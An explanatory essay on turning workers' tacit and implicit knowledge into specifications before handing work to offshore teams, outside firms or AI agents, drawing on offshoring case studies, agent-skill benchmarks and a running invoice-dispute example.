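# Codifying Tacit Work into Specifications Before Delegating It to Outsiders or AI

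## Tacit work, specifications and delegation

People who do skilled work rarely have a full written account of how they do it. A payroll officer or a design engineer works partly from manuals and partly from habits and judgments built up over years. This causes little trouble until an organisation wants to hand the job to a team abroad, an outside firm, or an AI system that can now carry out office tasks over many steps. Someone must then turn what the worker knows into instructions, choose which parts of the work to send out, and decide how to judge the results. The client is the party that hands over the work, and the recipient is the person, firm or AI system that does it.

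### Tacit, implicit and explicit knowledge

The modern discussion starts with Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). His first example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist can keep her balance with no idea, or quite a wrong idea, of how she does it. Such knowledge is tacit, meaning that a person uses it but cannot fully put it into words. Polanyi found the same thing in perception. Any description of a friend's face fits millions of other people, yet anyone who knows the friend can pick him out at a glance. The British police of the time had witnesses build a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, but the picture served only as one clue among others. According to *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, an article on the education website infed, the better-known wording, "we can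 know more than we can tell", comes from his later book *The Tacit Dimension*.

Polanyi argued that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and only relies on its parts. A batsman watches the ball, and if he looks at his bat he misplays the stroke. Describing his grip therefore means describing something he was not attending to when he played well.

Polanyi also answered two objections that someone trying to write down a skill is likely to raise. The first is that an observer can study and list a performer's movements. He agreed, and thought such lists useful in training, but held that they are always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered every fragment must still discover the knack of combining them. The second is that people do teach skills, so they must be able to convey what they know. He replied that teaching succeeds only to the extent that pupils use their own intelligence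 to close the gap between the instruction and the performance. If he is right, how much a client needs to write down depends a good deal on who will read it.

Most of Polanyi's cases are bodily skills or acts of recognition, and it is not obvious how much of an office job resembles riding a bicycle. Much of what an experienced clerk has never written down she could explain perfectly well if somebody asked. The management researchers Griffith, Sawyer and Neale (2003), in *Virtualness and Knowledge in Teams*, made room for this middle case. They treated knowledge as a continuum and named three ranges along it:

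- Explicit knowledge already exists in words or figures that other people can use. A printed train timetable is an everyday example.
- Implicit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has stated but somebody could. A commuter who always boards the third carriage, because it stops beside the exit stairs, may never have mentioned the reason to anyone, but she could give it at once.
- Tacit knowledge lies at the far end, where nobody has put the knowledge into words and probably nobody could. The cyclist's balance belongs here.

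A single piece of work usually draws on all of them. Griffith and colleagues give the example of writing a research report. Published guidelines cover the format. Researchers also use routines that they pick up from mentors and co-authors and could describe with some effort. The ability to hook a reader and argue persuasively comes with experience, and Griffith and colleagues judge it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to articulate fully.

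Leonardi and Bailey (2008), in *Transformational Technologies and the Creation of New Work Practices*, used this division in their study of a carmaker that sent engineering tasks to India. They defined implicit knowledge as knowledge that is not yet declarative but "could be made so". Many other writers call all unwritten knowledge "tacit", which obscures a practical difference. A good interview can bring out implicit knowledge, but when work depends on tacit knowledge, the client may have to supply examples, let the recipient practise under supervision, or keep the work in-house.

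### Codification and specification

Codification means turning what people know into text, rules, examples or other records that others can use. A specification is narrower, setting out in writing what the recipient of one piece of work is to do, how, within what limits, and what counts as done well. An organisation can codify a great deal and still lack a specification, because a procedures manual often describes the steps at length without defining a good result.

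Even a careful specification depends on knowledge it doesn't contain. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) distinguishes codifiable knowledge, which manuals and databases can hold, from tacit knowledge, and adds that people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret codifiable knowledge and adapt it to real conditions. For example, a recipe's instruction to "season to taste" is explicit but of little use to someone who has never tasted the dish.

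An invented accounts office shows how these terms apply to ordinary work. The office receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month, and its software compares each one with the company's order. About 800 of them, or 8%, don't match. A clerk spends 12 minutes settling each mismatch, for a total of 160 hours a month, or roughly one full-time job. Some of the knowledge she uses is explicit, such as the spending limits in the finance manual. Some is implicit. For example, she knows that one supplier always adds freight to the invoice although the orders leave it out, and she would tell anyone who asked. Sometimes an invoice looks wrong to her before she can say why, which is tacit knowledge close to Polanyi's example of recognizing a familiar face.

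Suppose the office hands the 800 mismatches to someone else. It may split the job into modules, parts that can be done separately, such as finding the delivery record for each disputed order. Each module needs an interface, the agreed form in which its result passes to the next part. Sooner or later the recipient will meet a specification gap, a case that matters to the office but that the instructions do not settle, perhaps an invoice in which a supplier has merged two orders. If the recipient is an outside firm, the contract will probably contain a service-level agreement, which sets measured targets for speed, accuracy or availability. Approving every disputed invoice at the supplier's figure to meet a speed target would be specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated requirement while defeating its purpose. The time then spent correcting those payments, whether by the office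 or the recipient, would be rework.

### Offshoring, outsourcing and AI agents

People often use "offshoring" and "outsourcing" as synonyms, but offshoring concerns where the work is done and outsourcing concerns who does it. In *Offshoring of Services*, a review of 79 studies, Pisani and Ricart (2015) define services offshoring as the relocation abroad of activities that a company previously performed in its home country, whether the work stays inside the company (which the trade calls "captive") or moves to an outside provider. Outsourcing means paying another firm to do the work, at home or abroad. In business process outsourcing (BPO), that firm runs a whole recurring process, such as payroll, claims or customer service. If the accounts office opened its own centre in Manila, that would be offshoring without outsourcing. Hiring a local bookkeeping firm to run all its invoice handling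 would be BPO without offshoring, and hiring a Manila firm to do so would be both.

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as files, browsers and programs. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes agents in software work that navigate a codebase on their own, make plans and act on them with little human oversight. Bakal, who works at Yahoo, says these agents lack knowledge particular to one organisation, such as its naming conventions, its deployment rules and the reasons behind old decisions. The models learned general practice from public text, but more training on public text will not supply facts that only the company holds. Without these facts, an agent guesses, the user corrects it, and it runs into the next unwritten rule. Bakal points out that a newly hired engineer goes through the same cycle, but over weeks and months.

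An agent skill is one way to supply what is missing. It is a reusable package of instructions, examples and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In the common format, described on the Agent Skills website, the package is a folder built around one text file. The agent reads the full instructions only when a task matches the skill's short description. Anthropic, the AI company that devised the format, compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new hire.

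### From time study to agent skills

Attempts to write down what workers know are much older than computers. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, made this the first duty of management in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911). He observed that tradesmen had learned their methods by word of mouth or by watching others, so a trade might have fifty or a hundred ways of doing the same small operation. He wanted managers to gather this knowledge, classify it and reduce it to rules. His main tool was the time study, in which one person timed another's work with a stopwatch. The resulting specifications were written instructions, planned at least a day ahead, that set out what each man was to do, how he was to do it and exactly how long he should take.

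Taylor claimed that labourers at the Bethlehem Steel Company who had been loading about 12½ tons of pig iron a day could load 47. His story about the first man to do it is partly fictional and full of errors, so the figures deserve some caution. He also chose pig-iron handling because he considered it about the crudest labour there is. Timing movements with a stopwatch would capture very little of how a clerk decides whether to pay.

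Companies began moving services abroad only in the early 1990s, when better telecommunications and a growing international workforce made it less necessary to provide a service where the customer was. According to Pisani and Ricart, firms at first mainly contracted foreign providers to deliver basic services, and more recently turned to their own centres for complex work. The pieces of work sent abroad also became smaller. Carmakers had once sent the entire engineering of a vehicle, but shared digital files let them send a single task of a few hours, which Leonardi and Bailey call task-based offshoring. They add that the people at home were often experts while those abroad had far less experience, so the sender might have to explain much that a colleague would have understood from the file alone. Smaller tasks also mean more handovers, and each one may require further explanation.

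The latest stage began on 16 October 2025, when Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the skill format. The company made it an open standard that December. According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), registries where users list skills for others to review, rank and adopt appeared in 2026. On 22 October 2026 the standard moved to a neutral body, the Agentic AI Foundation. By then, Jones reports in the foundation's announcement, *Agent Skills*, more than 70 agent platforms supported the format, and people had published over a million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times. These numbers show that many people are writing down how they work, or at least copying what others wrote, but they are little evidence of quality. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that people were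 refining and completing their skills, but that checking, recovery from failure and security were all underdeveloped.

In The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), the columnist Sarah O'Connor argues that employers of professionals now face Taylor's problem again, because the knowledge that would make AI useful in many workplaces is in employees' heads. Her best evidence is from Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm that tried several general-purpose models on picking out relevant items from news stories and financial documents. The models were right about half the time, and better-written instructions did not help. The firm then used its own experts and data to train a smaller model further, and accuracy rose to about 85%. This is one firm's experience with one task, but it fits Polanyi's argument fairly well, because the experts could help train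 a model to make judgments that they could not put into a prompt.

### How an AI recipient differs from a contractor

Two differences between an AI agent and a human contractor matter most for delegation. The agent is very cheap and fast, and it usually starts each task with no memory of earlier ones unless someone gives it records.

An AI agent's low cost and high speed let a client develop a specification by testing and revising it. If the accounts office wanted a contractor to try out new instructions on last month's 800 mismatches, it would pay for about 160 hours of labour, and would be unlikely to do so twice. With an agent, it can run the whole batch, correct the instructions and run it again the same day. Somebody still has to read the results of each run, and that person's time gets no cheaper, so the expense shifts from doing the work towards describing and checking it.

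An agent's lack of memory has the opposite effect. A contractor's clerk who asks in March about the supplier that adds freight does not need to ask again in April, but an agent left to itself will not remember the answer. *Learn the AI SDLC* (Talele, August 2026), a guide for programmers, opens with a user who has typed the same instructions four times in a week because each new session starts afresh.

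Memory features have reduced this difference but not removed it. Some AI products now keep notes from earlier sessions and give them to the model in later ones, and Anthropic recommends asking its agent to record its own successes and mistakes in a skill as it works. Even so, only what is in the notes carries over. It is unclear how much automatic notes help in ordinary office work, and the popularity of skills suggests that many users do not rely on these notes. For Jones, a large part of a skill's appeal is that people need not explain the same requirements every time. The contrast with human contractors is also not absolute, since their staff leave and take what they have learned with them.

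Keeping records also has drawbacks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so records leave less room for the task itself. Bakal cites one study in which files of standing instructions cut agents' running time by 28%, and another in which carelessly assembled files lowered the success rate and raised costs by more than 20%. At Yahoo, where Bakal's framework produced 87 skills, 67 engineers who answered a survey reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week each. That is encouraging, though it rests on the engineers' own estimates. Records also go out of date. In the accounts office, someone would have to add that one supplier's freight habit to the agent's instructions, and remove it when the supplier changed its billing.

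## What a written description leaves out

Even an accurate, up-to-date record can lack things its reader needs. The fullest account of how this happens is Leonardi and Bailey's study of the carmaker that sent engineering tasks to India. The recipients were trained engineers who used the same software as the senders, but they often made mistakes when they had only a short written request to work from.

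### A carmaker sends simulation tasks to India

The company, which Leonardi and Bailey call International Automobile Corporation, opened its Indian centre in 2003 solely to do work for its other engineering centres. Performance engineers in Mexico and the United States sent it tasks from their work testing vehicles by computer simulation. These engineers build a model from the designers' drawings and calculate how the vehicle will behave in, for example, a crash. Because all of this work is digital, managers expected it to be easy to send abroad. One said, "It's like sending a bumper, but the postage is free."

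The US managers believed that the Indian engineers needed to be able to run the software and to understand models that other people had made with it. The managers thought this understanding came from knowing the software and the engineering principles that universities teach. The Indian engineers had the degrees and were fully adept with the tools, so the managers expected a brief form with the details of each job to be enough.

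Leonardi and Bailey observed engineers at the three sites for a total of 10.5 months and interviewed 65 people. They then surveyed the 122 Mexican and US engineers who had sent work to India, and 118 replied. They also obtained logs in which managers had recorded 163 of the tasks over two years.

One Mexican engineer said he first filled in the form as intended, but the jobs always came back with problems. He switched to e-mails followed by phone calls, which worked better, though "something was still missing". Finally, he put pictures of his earlier models into a slide presentation and covered them with arrows to show what the recipient should pay attention to. That worked best, but he complained that it took "a hell of a lot of time". His colleagues in Mexico typically did the same.

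Two errors show what the short requests had left out. A crash model divides a vehicle's surfaces into a mesh of small shapes, and a finer mesh gives a more precise result but takes longer to compute. A simulated frontal crash needs fine detail only at the front of the vehicle, but one Indian engineer also meshed the rear door at five millimetres. The model was technically sound, so the software's error checks could not catch the mistake, but it would have taken far too long to run. The person who found the mistake expected to spend three or four hours fixing it.

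The other error concerned a truck's fuel system. The engineer built half of the model and used the software's mirror function to produce the other half, which gave the truck a filler pipe and a fuel door on both sides. Most of the Indian engineers had grown up in families without a car, and many had never driven one.

Leonardi and Bailey explain such errors with a distinction from Black, Carlile and Repenning. Operational knowledge is knowing how to use a tool, such as how to build a mesh or run an analysis. Diagnostic knowledge is the ability to interpret what the tool produces, such as seeing from a mesh why its maker built it that way. The managers had assumed that anyone with operational knowledge and a degree would also have diagnostic knowledge. An accounts office could make the same assumption about a new clerk who can open, amend and approve a disputed invoice in the software but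 can't tell from the figures what the dispute is about.

People at the home sites made up for what the recipients lacked by developing five new work practices that the managers had not planned for.

| Practice | What people did | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Defining requirements | Spelled out which analysis to run, which model to build for it, and what to change if certain results or errors appeared | Engineers in Mexico, coordinators in the US |
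| Monitoring progress | Phoned and e-mailed to find out how a job was going and to stress the deadline | Engineers in Mexico, coordinators in the US |
| Fixing returns | Inspected the returned models and repaired them | Engineers in Mexico, coordinators in the US |
| Routing tasks | Asked about the Indian centre's workload every week and timed new jobs to suit | Coordinators only |
| Filtering quality | Compared returned work with the requirements and sent back what fell short before the US engineer saw it | Coordinators only |

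As the table indicates, each engineer in Mexico dealt directly with an engineer in India, while the US centre used three coordinators as intermediaries. A US engineer gave a coordinator a very brief outline, and the coordinator wrote the full requirements, phoned India nearly every day and dealt with faulty work. The US managers did not know how much of this the coordinators did, considered them superfluous and were working to remove them. The brief outlines seemed to work because the coordinators were expanding them.

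The US engineers rated the arrangement much higher than the Mexican engineers did. Leonardi and Bailey report pooled averages and test statistics rather than country averages, but working back from these gives US ratings of roughly 4.1 to 4.4 out of 5 for quality, speed and time saved, and Mexican ratings of about 2. One Mexican engineer said that at the busiest point he had spent almost four hours a day making sure that things with India were going well.

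The logs make the Mexican arrangement look less bad. Mexican engineers spent significantly more time than US engineers explaining each task and reworking the result, about 13 hours against 8 by the same arithmetic. But they also sent much larger tasks, which they expected to take 125.6 hours on average, compared with 49.7 hours for the US engineers' tasks. Their overhead was therefore smaller relative to the size of the job, at about 11% against 16%, and the US figure excludes the coordinators' hours.

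The Indian engineers preferred working with the Mexican engineers. If a coordinator's slides left out an assumption, the question had to go through the coordinator to the US engineer and back. The coordinator might also specialize in structures but be passing on a task about crashes. With the Mexican engineers, they could study a model, ask why its maker had set it up that way, and learn enough to earn more interesting work. The tasks from Mexico were larger, which fits this account, although size is only a rough sign of complexity.

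All this evidence comes from one firm and one occupation. Leonardi and Bailey measured how effective people thought the arrangement was, and had no data on costs. Engineers who spent more time defining, monitoring and fixing tasks gave lower ratings, but this is only a correlation, since a task that goes badly would produce both the extra hours and the low rating. The US engineers were also rating work that coordinators had already fixed. These limits mostly affect the comparison between Mexico and the US. The evidence that capable engineers misread brief instructions is much firmer because it comes from direct observation.

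### Five kinds of loss

The carmaker's short requests lacked several different things, which are worth separating because a client has to supply them in different ways.

The most basic omission is the purpose of the work. Before an Indian engineer could decide how to improve an existing model, somebody had to tell him what it was for. The over-fine mesh is an example of this omission, since how much detail the rear door needs depends entirely on which crash the engineers are simulating. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on how to tell whether software does what people need, gives the example of a folding paper cup. A drawing of the cup's outline doesn't show that it must hold water, at least briefly, or that people will throw it away afterwards, so a manufacturer could match the outline perfectly with a material that leaks.

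A description may also fail to direct the reader's attention. A model of a whole vehicle has a huge number of features, and the Mexican engineer used arrows to point out the few that mattered. Experts have difficulty thinking to do this when they write because, as Polanyi explained, they rely on such details in a skilled performance without attending to them.

Exceptions are hard to write down because there are so many of them. An engineer who does a job himself has to deal only with the problems that arise, but when he writes instructions for someone else, he has to think through every problem that might. This is largely why the slides took so long. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Weiss, 2026) describes a further problem when experts turn what they know into instructions for an AI system. With each revision, the instructions become more structured, and the expert becomes less alert to anything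 the structure doesn't cover.

A written description also leaves out how parts of the work depend on each other. The performance engineers' models relied on details such as material properties and the number of welds, which they had to confirm with the design engineers. At home, they could sort out a mistake in these details by walking down the corridor, but a task sent to India with the wrong details stalled while messages went back and forth.

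Finally, a description seldom explains when a perfectly good rule should not apply. Building half of a vehicle and mirroring it is a sensible way to save effort, because vehicles are nearly symmetrical. The fuel filler is a case where the reason for the rule fails. This differs from an ordinary exception, which the writer knows about and could list. Here nobody has listed the case, and the reader has to recognise that the rule has stopped making sense. (An expert may also leave things out deliberately, but that is a problem of incentives more than of description.)

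### Why rules need a competent reader

According to a well-known argument, a client can never fully fix these omissions by writing more, because each added rule also needs interpreting.

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the classic example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding two does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. The teacher can add another rule to exclude what he did, but the pupil may misunderstand that rule too, and so on without end. At some point the explanations have to stop, and the pupil either goes on as other people do or doesn't. For Wittgenstein, following a rule is a practice that people learn from one another, which the wording of the rule cannot replace.

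Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked at Xerox, made a related argument about machines in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She watched people use a photocopier with a computerised help system. Its designers had based the instructions on a plan of what a user would be doing at each stage. The system could detect only a few of the user's actions, such as pressing a button, so it sometimes gave the next instruction to someone who had misunderstood the last one. Suchman concluded that people draw on a plan as they respond to circumstances, but the plan doesn't determine in advance what they will do.

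Perhaps the best empirical case is the sociologist Harry Collins's 1974 study of laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with someone who had built a working laser, and contact with a go-between who had not built one was not enough. The Indian engineers made much the same complaint about the coordinators.

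I think the argument is right that no text is sufficient by itself. Instructions could always be misread, but that does not mean a particular reader will misread them. Nearly everybody who learns to add two, for example, writes 1,002 after 1,000.

There is also an empirical objection that much of the knowledge people call tacit is only implicit. Leonardi and Bailey write that the senders in their case struggled with the sheer quantity of specific knowledge they had to write down, not with articulating "something they knew innately, tacitly, or holistically". Instructions from Mexico looked just like instructions from the United States, which suggests that the engineers were recording common professional knowledge, with little specific to one place. Leonardi and Bailey compare the senders' difficulty to the "common-sense problem" in artificial intelligence, the difficulty of spelling out every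 basic step to a person or machine with no prior knowledge of a practice.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) also supports the objection. In the study, a language model extracted tutoring knowledge from records of experts' conversations, and researchers compared the result with what the experts wrote about their own methods. The model's version led to better responses and was better for training novices, significantly narrowing the gap between them and the experts. Evidently, the experts had failed to state some knowledge that could be put into words. Polanyi could reply that he had always allowed for observers who list the parts of a skill, and that the gap narrowed but did not close. Even so, an expert's inability to explain her skill is weak evidence that nobody could explain it.

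### Coding agents that miss unwritten conventions

*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when AI agents write code inside an existing project without knowing its unwritten conventions. The study first gave tasks from specialised software projects to OpenHands, an agent running on the model DeepSeek-V3.2. The agent could read every file in the project, and its code passed all the tests in 19.1% of tasks.

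The researchers then supplied the source code of every existing component that the correct answer relied on, which raised the success rate by about a fifth, to roughly 23%. When they had the agent explore the project and added its summaries, the relative gain was only 4.8%. The remaining failures were therefore not mainly due to the agent looking in the wrong files.

In one of the failed tasks, the agent had to write a function that sets up a search engine for passages of text. Its code ran without error and followed the patterns in the surrounding files, but it failed every test because it broke two unwritten conventions. First, the project puts each user's query into a standard template before converting it to numbers for comparison. The passages must go into the same template for the numbers to be comparable, but the agent converted them without it. Second, the function had to register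 its language model in a shared directory, where later stages of the program look it up. The agent did not do this, so those stages would have switched to a default model without warning.

Both mistakes concern how parts depend on each other. As with the over-fine mesh, the work was technically sound and no automatic error appeared. The record of the agent's reasoning shows no sign that it suspected a gap, and it never looked for the missing information. This is worse than an ordinary vague prompt, which a careful reader can at least recognize as vague and ask about.

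Jiang and colleagues' remedy, also called PRAXIS, makes the agent practise. They remove the body of an existing function from the project, have the agent rewrite it from a description, and compare what the two versions do with the same inputs. The agent gets up to three rounds to correct the differences, and if it still fails, it sees the original. It then writes down what it had been missing, the evidence for it, and when it matters. The system attaches each note to the relevant code, copies it to connected code where it also applies, and shows it to the agent whenever the agent opens that code. The practice functions were separate from the test tasks.

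With these notes, the success rate rose from 19.1% to 32.1%, against 27.5% for the best rival method. When the notes came from reading the source code instead of from practice, the rate fell to 27.5%. When the agent had to retrieve notes through a similarity search instead of receiving them automatically, the rate was 28.2%. GPT-5.5 gained the most, rising from 16.0% to 42.8%, while Qwen3.6-Plus rose only from 26.0% to 27.5%. On a different set of tasks, fixing bugs in scientific software, the rate rose from 27.2% to 31.2%.

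Two engineers sorted a sample of 75 notes. The largest group, about 35%, were business rules specific to the project. Others covered how to call certain functions, assumptions built into one component about another, and how the project handles failures.

Jiang and colleagues call all this tacit knowledge and say it exists only in developers' minds, which seems too strong, because the agent recovered it from the code by trial and comparison and then wrote it down. In the stricter vocabulary, it was implicit. The finding is still important, because access to every file did not help an agent that did not know what to look for. It does not fully explain the failures, though, since even the best combination failed more than half the tasks.

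Practitioners report the same difficulty. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed another 80. One of the six main challenges they identified was that agents could not access knowledge nobody had written down.

### What a model's general knowledge can make good

Most research on outsourcing had assumed that a supplier knows the trade and needs to learn the client's own practices. Leonardi and Bailey were surprised to find that the Indian engineers lacked knowledge of the trade itself. For an AI agent, the usual assumption is probably close to the truth. A current model would very likely know that a truck has its fuel filler on one side, and that a frontal crash test does not need a fine mesh at the back. It still lacks the company-specific knowledge that Bakal described. According to *Organizational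 Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026), this knowledge includes ways of handling exceptions and varies even between teams.

Experiments with agent skills give some idea of how much models already know. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tested 98 programming skills, and 92 made no statistically significant difference. The average success rate was 76.6% without skills and 76.9% with them. The few that helped raised the rate by up to 17.7 percentage points by supplying steps the agent would otherwise have skipped. Others lowered it by up to 17 points because the agent followed the skill's template and disregarded the actual task. Writing down general programming practice for such an agent is therefore mostly a waste of time.

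Results differ outside programming. *SkillsBench* (2026), which covers many kinds of work, found that human-curated skills improved results in all 18 combinations of model and agent software tested. In three of those combinations, it also tested skills that the agents wrote themselves before starting. These lowered success by 8 to 12 points, while human-curated skills raised it by 18 to 25 points. The benefit also seems to vary considerably by field. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites gains of 51.9 points in healthcare and 4.5 in software engineering from the benchmark's first version, though the later version puts the software gain at 11.6.

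Some of these gains come from better calculation rather than from knowledge the models lacked. In the financial tasks of *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), human-curated skills raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528, in good part by giving the models working calculation tools. Skills the models wrote for themselves barely changed the score. The gain from the curated skills was 0.278 in portfolio construction, where they contained tested programs for the calculations, and only 0.054 in the analysis of companies' fundamentals.

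Models can produce good skills, even though the ones they wrote for themselves failed. *Skill∞* (2026) optimises a skill automatically from a generic starting point, and reached 60.7% on SkillsBench tasks, compared with 56.4% for human-curated skills and 45.5% with no skill. Together with PRAXIS, this suggests that models are poor at writing down in advance what they will need, and considerably better when a method makes them develop it.

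For the accounts office and its disputed invoices, the division of labour might look roughly like this:

| What the description omits | What a model can probably supply | What the office has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why firms compare invoices with orders | That it would rather pay a small disputed sum than lose a scarce supplier |
| What to notice | Common signs of a duplicate or fraudulent invoice | Which suppliers' invoices deserve a second look |
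| Exceptions | The usual treatment of tax and part deliveries | That one supplier always adds freight |
| How parts depend on each other | That a payment changes the ledger and the cash forecast | That another team relies on the code the clerk gives each dispute |
| When a rule should not apply | The usual reasons for a spending limit | Who may waive it, and when they have done so before |

An agent could recover some of the right-hand column from records. The office has hundreds of settled disputes from previous months, and the agent could attempt them, compare its decisions with the clerk's and note the differences, much as PRAXIS does with code. It would soon find the freight habit. It would struggle more with the scarce supplier, because the records show that the clerk paid but may not show why. Without that reason, the agent wouldn't know to stop paying if the supplier stopped being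 scarce.

The last row is the hardest to fill from records. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026), a position paper on software development, argues that human developers resist contradictory instructions because they remember earlier decisions and know how the organisation works, whereas an agent without that history has no basis for objecting. The paper does not test this claim experimentally, and a capable model can spot a plain contradiction in its instructions. It is less likely to notice when a clear, consistent instruction is wrong for a particular office. For example, the instructions may set a spending limit that everyone in the office knows the finance director suspends in the last week of the year.

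## Choosing which work to specify and hand over

Some jobs need far more explaining than others, so a client should choose which job to hand over before writing instructions. Research on offshoring provides several tests for this choice. It also shows that clients can easily overlook one of the main costs, the time their own staff spend explaining, checking and correcting.

### Which work can move

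*Global Disaggregation of Information-Intensive Services* (Apte and Mason, 1995) gives an early set of three tests for service work. Work moves most easily if it consists mainly of handling symbols, such as words, figures or drawings, requires little contact with customers, and does not require anyone to be in a particular place. A job that fails one of these tests may still contain parts that pass. In the accounts office, settling a disputed invoice mostly means comparing documents, which someone could do anywhere. But the clerk sometimes phones a supplier she has dealt with for years, and occasionally somebody has to count boxes in the warehouse. The office could send out the comparison of documents and keep the rest.

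Work that passes all three tests can be handed over, but the recipient may still do it badly. The carmaker's simulation tasks were entirely digital and involved no customers, yet engineers in Mexico spent hours explaining and repairing them. In *Is the World Flat or Spiky?*, Mithas and Whitaker (2007) studied which service occupations are most likely to move abroad. They argued that work with a high information content moves more easily because people can codify it, standardise it and divide it into modules. However, occupations that also required high skill appeared relatively less vulnerable to being moved. An actuary and a data-entry clerk both handle figures all day, but a manual could probably cover much more of the clerk's job.

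### Whether the client can codify and measure it

In 2003, a well-known American company, which Aron and Singh (2005) call Alpha Corp. in *Getting Offshoring Right*, hired an Indian firm to help keep customers who seemed likely to leave. The Indian firm's employees phoned these customers and offered them fee waivers, upgrades and free financial products. The employees were enthusiastic but had little experience of selling products such as disability insurance, so they didn't know how to interpret customers' reactions. When a customer asked for a different incentive, they often put the customer on hold to ask Alpha Corp.'s supervisors whether to agree. Demands on Alpha Corp.'s marketing managers grew, and the company kept fewer customers than it had hoped.

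The Indian employees evidently had no instructions that settled how much to concede to a particular customer. Judging this was harder than listing the permitted offers, which would have been easy.

Aron and Singh attribute this kind of operational risk to two causes. The first is a client's failure to codify the work, by which they mean documenting what employees do, the situations they face and the right response to each. They argue that if a bank has written rules for granting loans and resolving exceptions, managers on any continent can apply them with minimal supervision. The carmaker's experience suggests this is too optimistic, since trained engineers misread instructions that the senders considered adequate.

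The second cause is a lack of good measures of quality. Many companies devise these measures only when they outsource, so they cannot tell whether the provider is doing better or worse than their own staff did. Aron and Singh recommend measuring and improving a process in-house before sending it elsewhere. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers moved some software development offshore in 2002, it set measures for cost, quality and speed and checked them monthly. After a year, its providers had beaten the savings target and matched the bank's own quality, but they were slow to deliver new systems. The bank could spot this problem and act on it because it had measured speed separately.

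Combining the two causes gives four kinds of process:

| Kind of process | Can the client codify the work? | Can it measure the quality? | Risk of sending it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Yes | Yes | Very low |
| Codifiable | Mostly, but only trained professionals such as accountants can do it | To some extent | Manageable if the client can measure the end result, otherwise very high |
| Opaque | Yes | No | Moderate, and the client has to inspect samples |
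| Noncodifiable | No, because events and responses vary too much | Sometimes, with difficulty | High, and the client has to supervise closely |

Insurance underwriting is an opaque process. An insurer can write rules for accepting customers, but it can't easily tell how well an employee applied them, because the insured event may never happen. As an example of a noncodifiable process, Aron and Singh describe how Ford outsourced suppliers' inquiries to the Indian company Allsec in 2003. Allsec's employees worked on Ford's premises in Chennai, where Ford's managers could help them make decisions as the calls came in. This made up for the lack of written rules but took a good deal of the managers' time.

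A client also has to consider how valuable the process is. At an American maker of computer and communications equipment, executives ranked six finance processes by how much each helped create value for customers and capture some of it for the company. They ranked invoice verification, payment authorisation and the reporting of revenue and expenses lowest, and decided these could go offshore. They kept the management of working capital, along with the float for suppliers and dealers, where even a few errors could hurt those businesses financially.

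This ranking favors invoice verification, but the accounts office's disputed invoices are likely to be harder to codify than the process as a whole. The office's software already handles invoices that match their orders, which leaves the 800 mismatches that a simple rule could not settle. Among these, a dispute over one supplier's usual freight charge is close to transparent, while an invoice that merges two orders may need somebody's judgment. The office should therefore apply the tests to the particular cases it plans to send.

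### Whether the provider can hold the client to ransom

Aron and Singh also warn about what can happen after a client dismisses the people who used to do the work. One provider, which archived and analysed insurance claims, raised its price by 65% when its contract came up for renewal. The client had almost no processing capacity left, so it paid the new price for a year before moving its business elsewhere. The danger is greater when the work depends on a lot of tacit knowledge, because the client would have to train a replacement from the beginning.

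Aron and Singh suggest several protections for the client. A contract can require the provider to keep doing the work at an agreed price after the contract expires, for 150% of the time the provider first took to reach the required quality. If that took 12 months, the client would have 18 months to find an alternative. The client can also divide the work between two providers or keep enough of its own staff to take the process back.

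An AI supplier probably has less power of this kind if the client owns the written instructions. Many agent platforms support the same skill format, so the client can move its skills to another supplier's model, although it would need to test them again. Losing the in-house staff is still a serious risk. If nobody in the accounts office can still settle a disputed invoice, the office can't easily tell whether an agent has settled one correctly or keep the agent's instructions up to date.

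### What delegation cost in practice

*Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India* (Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl, 2008) examines what clients spend beyond their payments to the provider. The researchers interviewed people on both sides of six projects that a large German financial firm had outsourced to Indian providers. They found four kinds of extra cost: the time the firm's staff spent specifying and designing the software, transferring knowledge to the provider, controlling the quality of its work, and coordinating the two teams.

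The table lists the projects in descending order of how much knowledge particular to the firm they required. The ratings are the researchers' own.

| Project | Knowledge particular to the firm | Cost of specification, design and knowledge transfer | Cost of coordination and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the current-account system | High | High | Low to medium |
| Building a billing system for corporate payments | High | Medium | High |
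| Maintaining an old payment platform | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium |
| Maintaining a subsidiary's payment software | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium |
| Maintaining corporate customers' access systems | Medium | Low | Low |
| Building an information portal | Low to medium | Medium | Low to medium |

Extra costs were generally highest where the provider needed the most firm-specific knowledge. The current-account project replaced two systems that the firm had built up over almost 30 years. They contained business rules that even the responsible department no longer knew. The firm had planned for the provider to do 60% of the work, but one manager said the firm's own staff ended up doing 70%. On the billing project, the firm took back control of everything except the programming. The project manager needed three more people to coordinate the work, which he said could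 easily add €600,000 to the cost.

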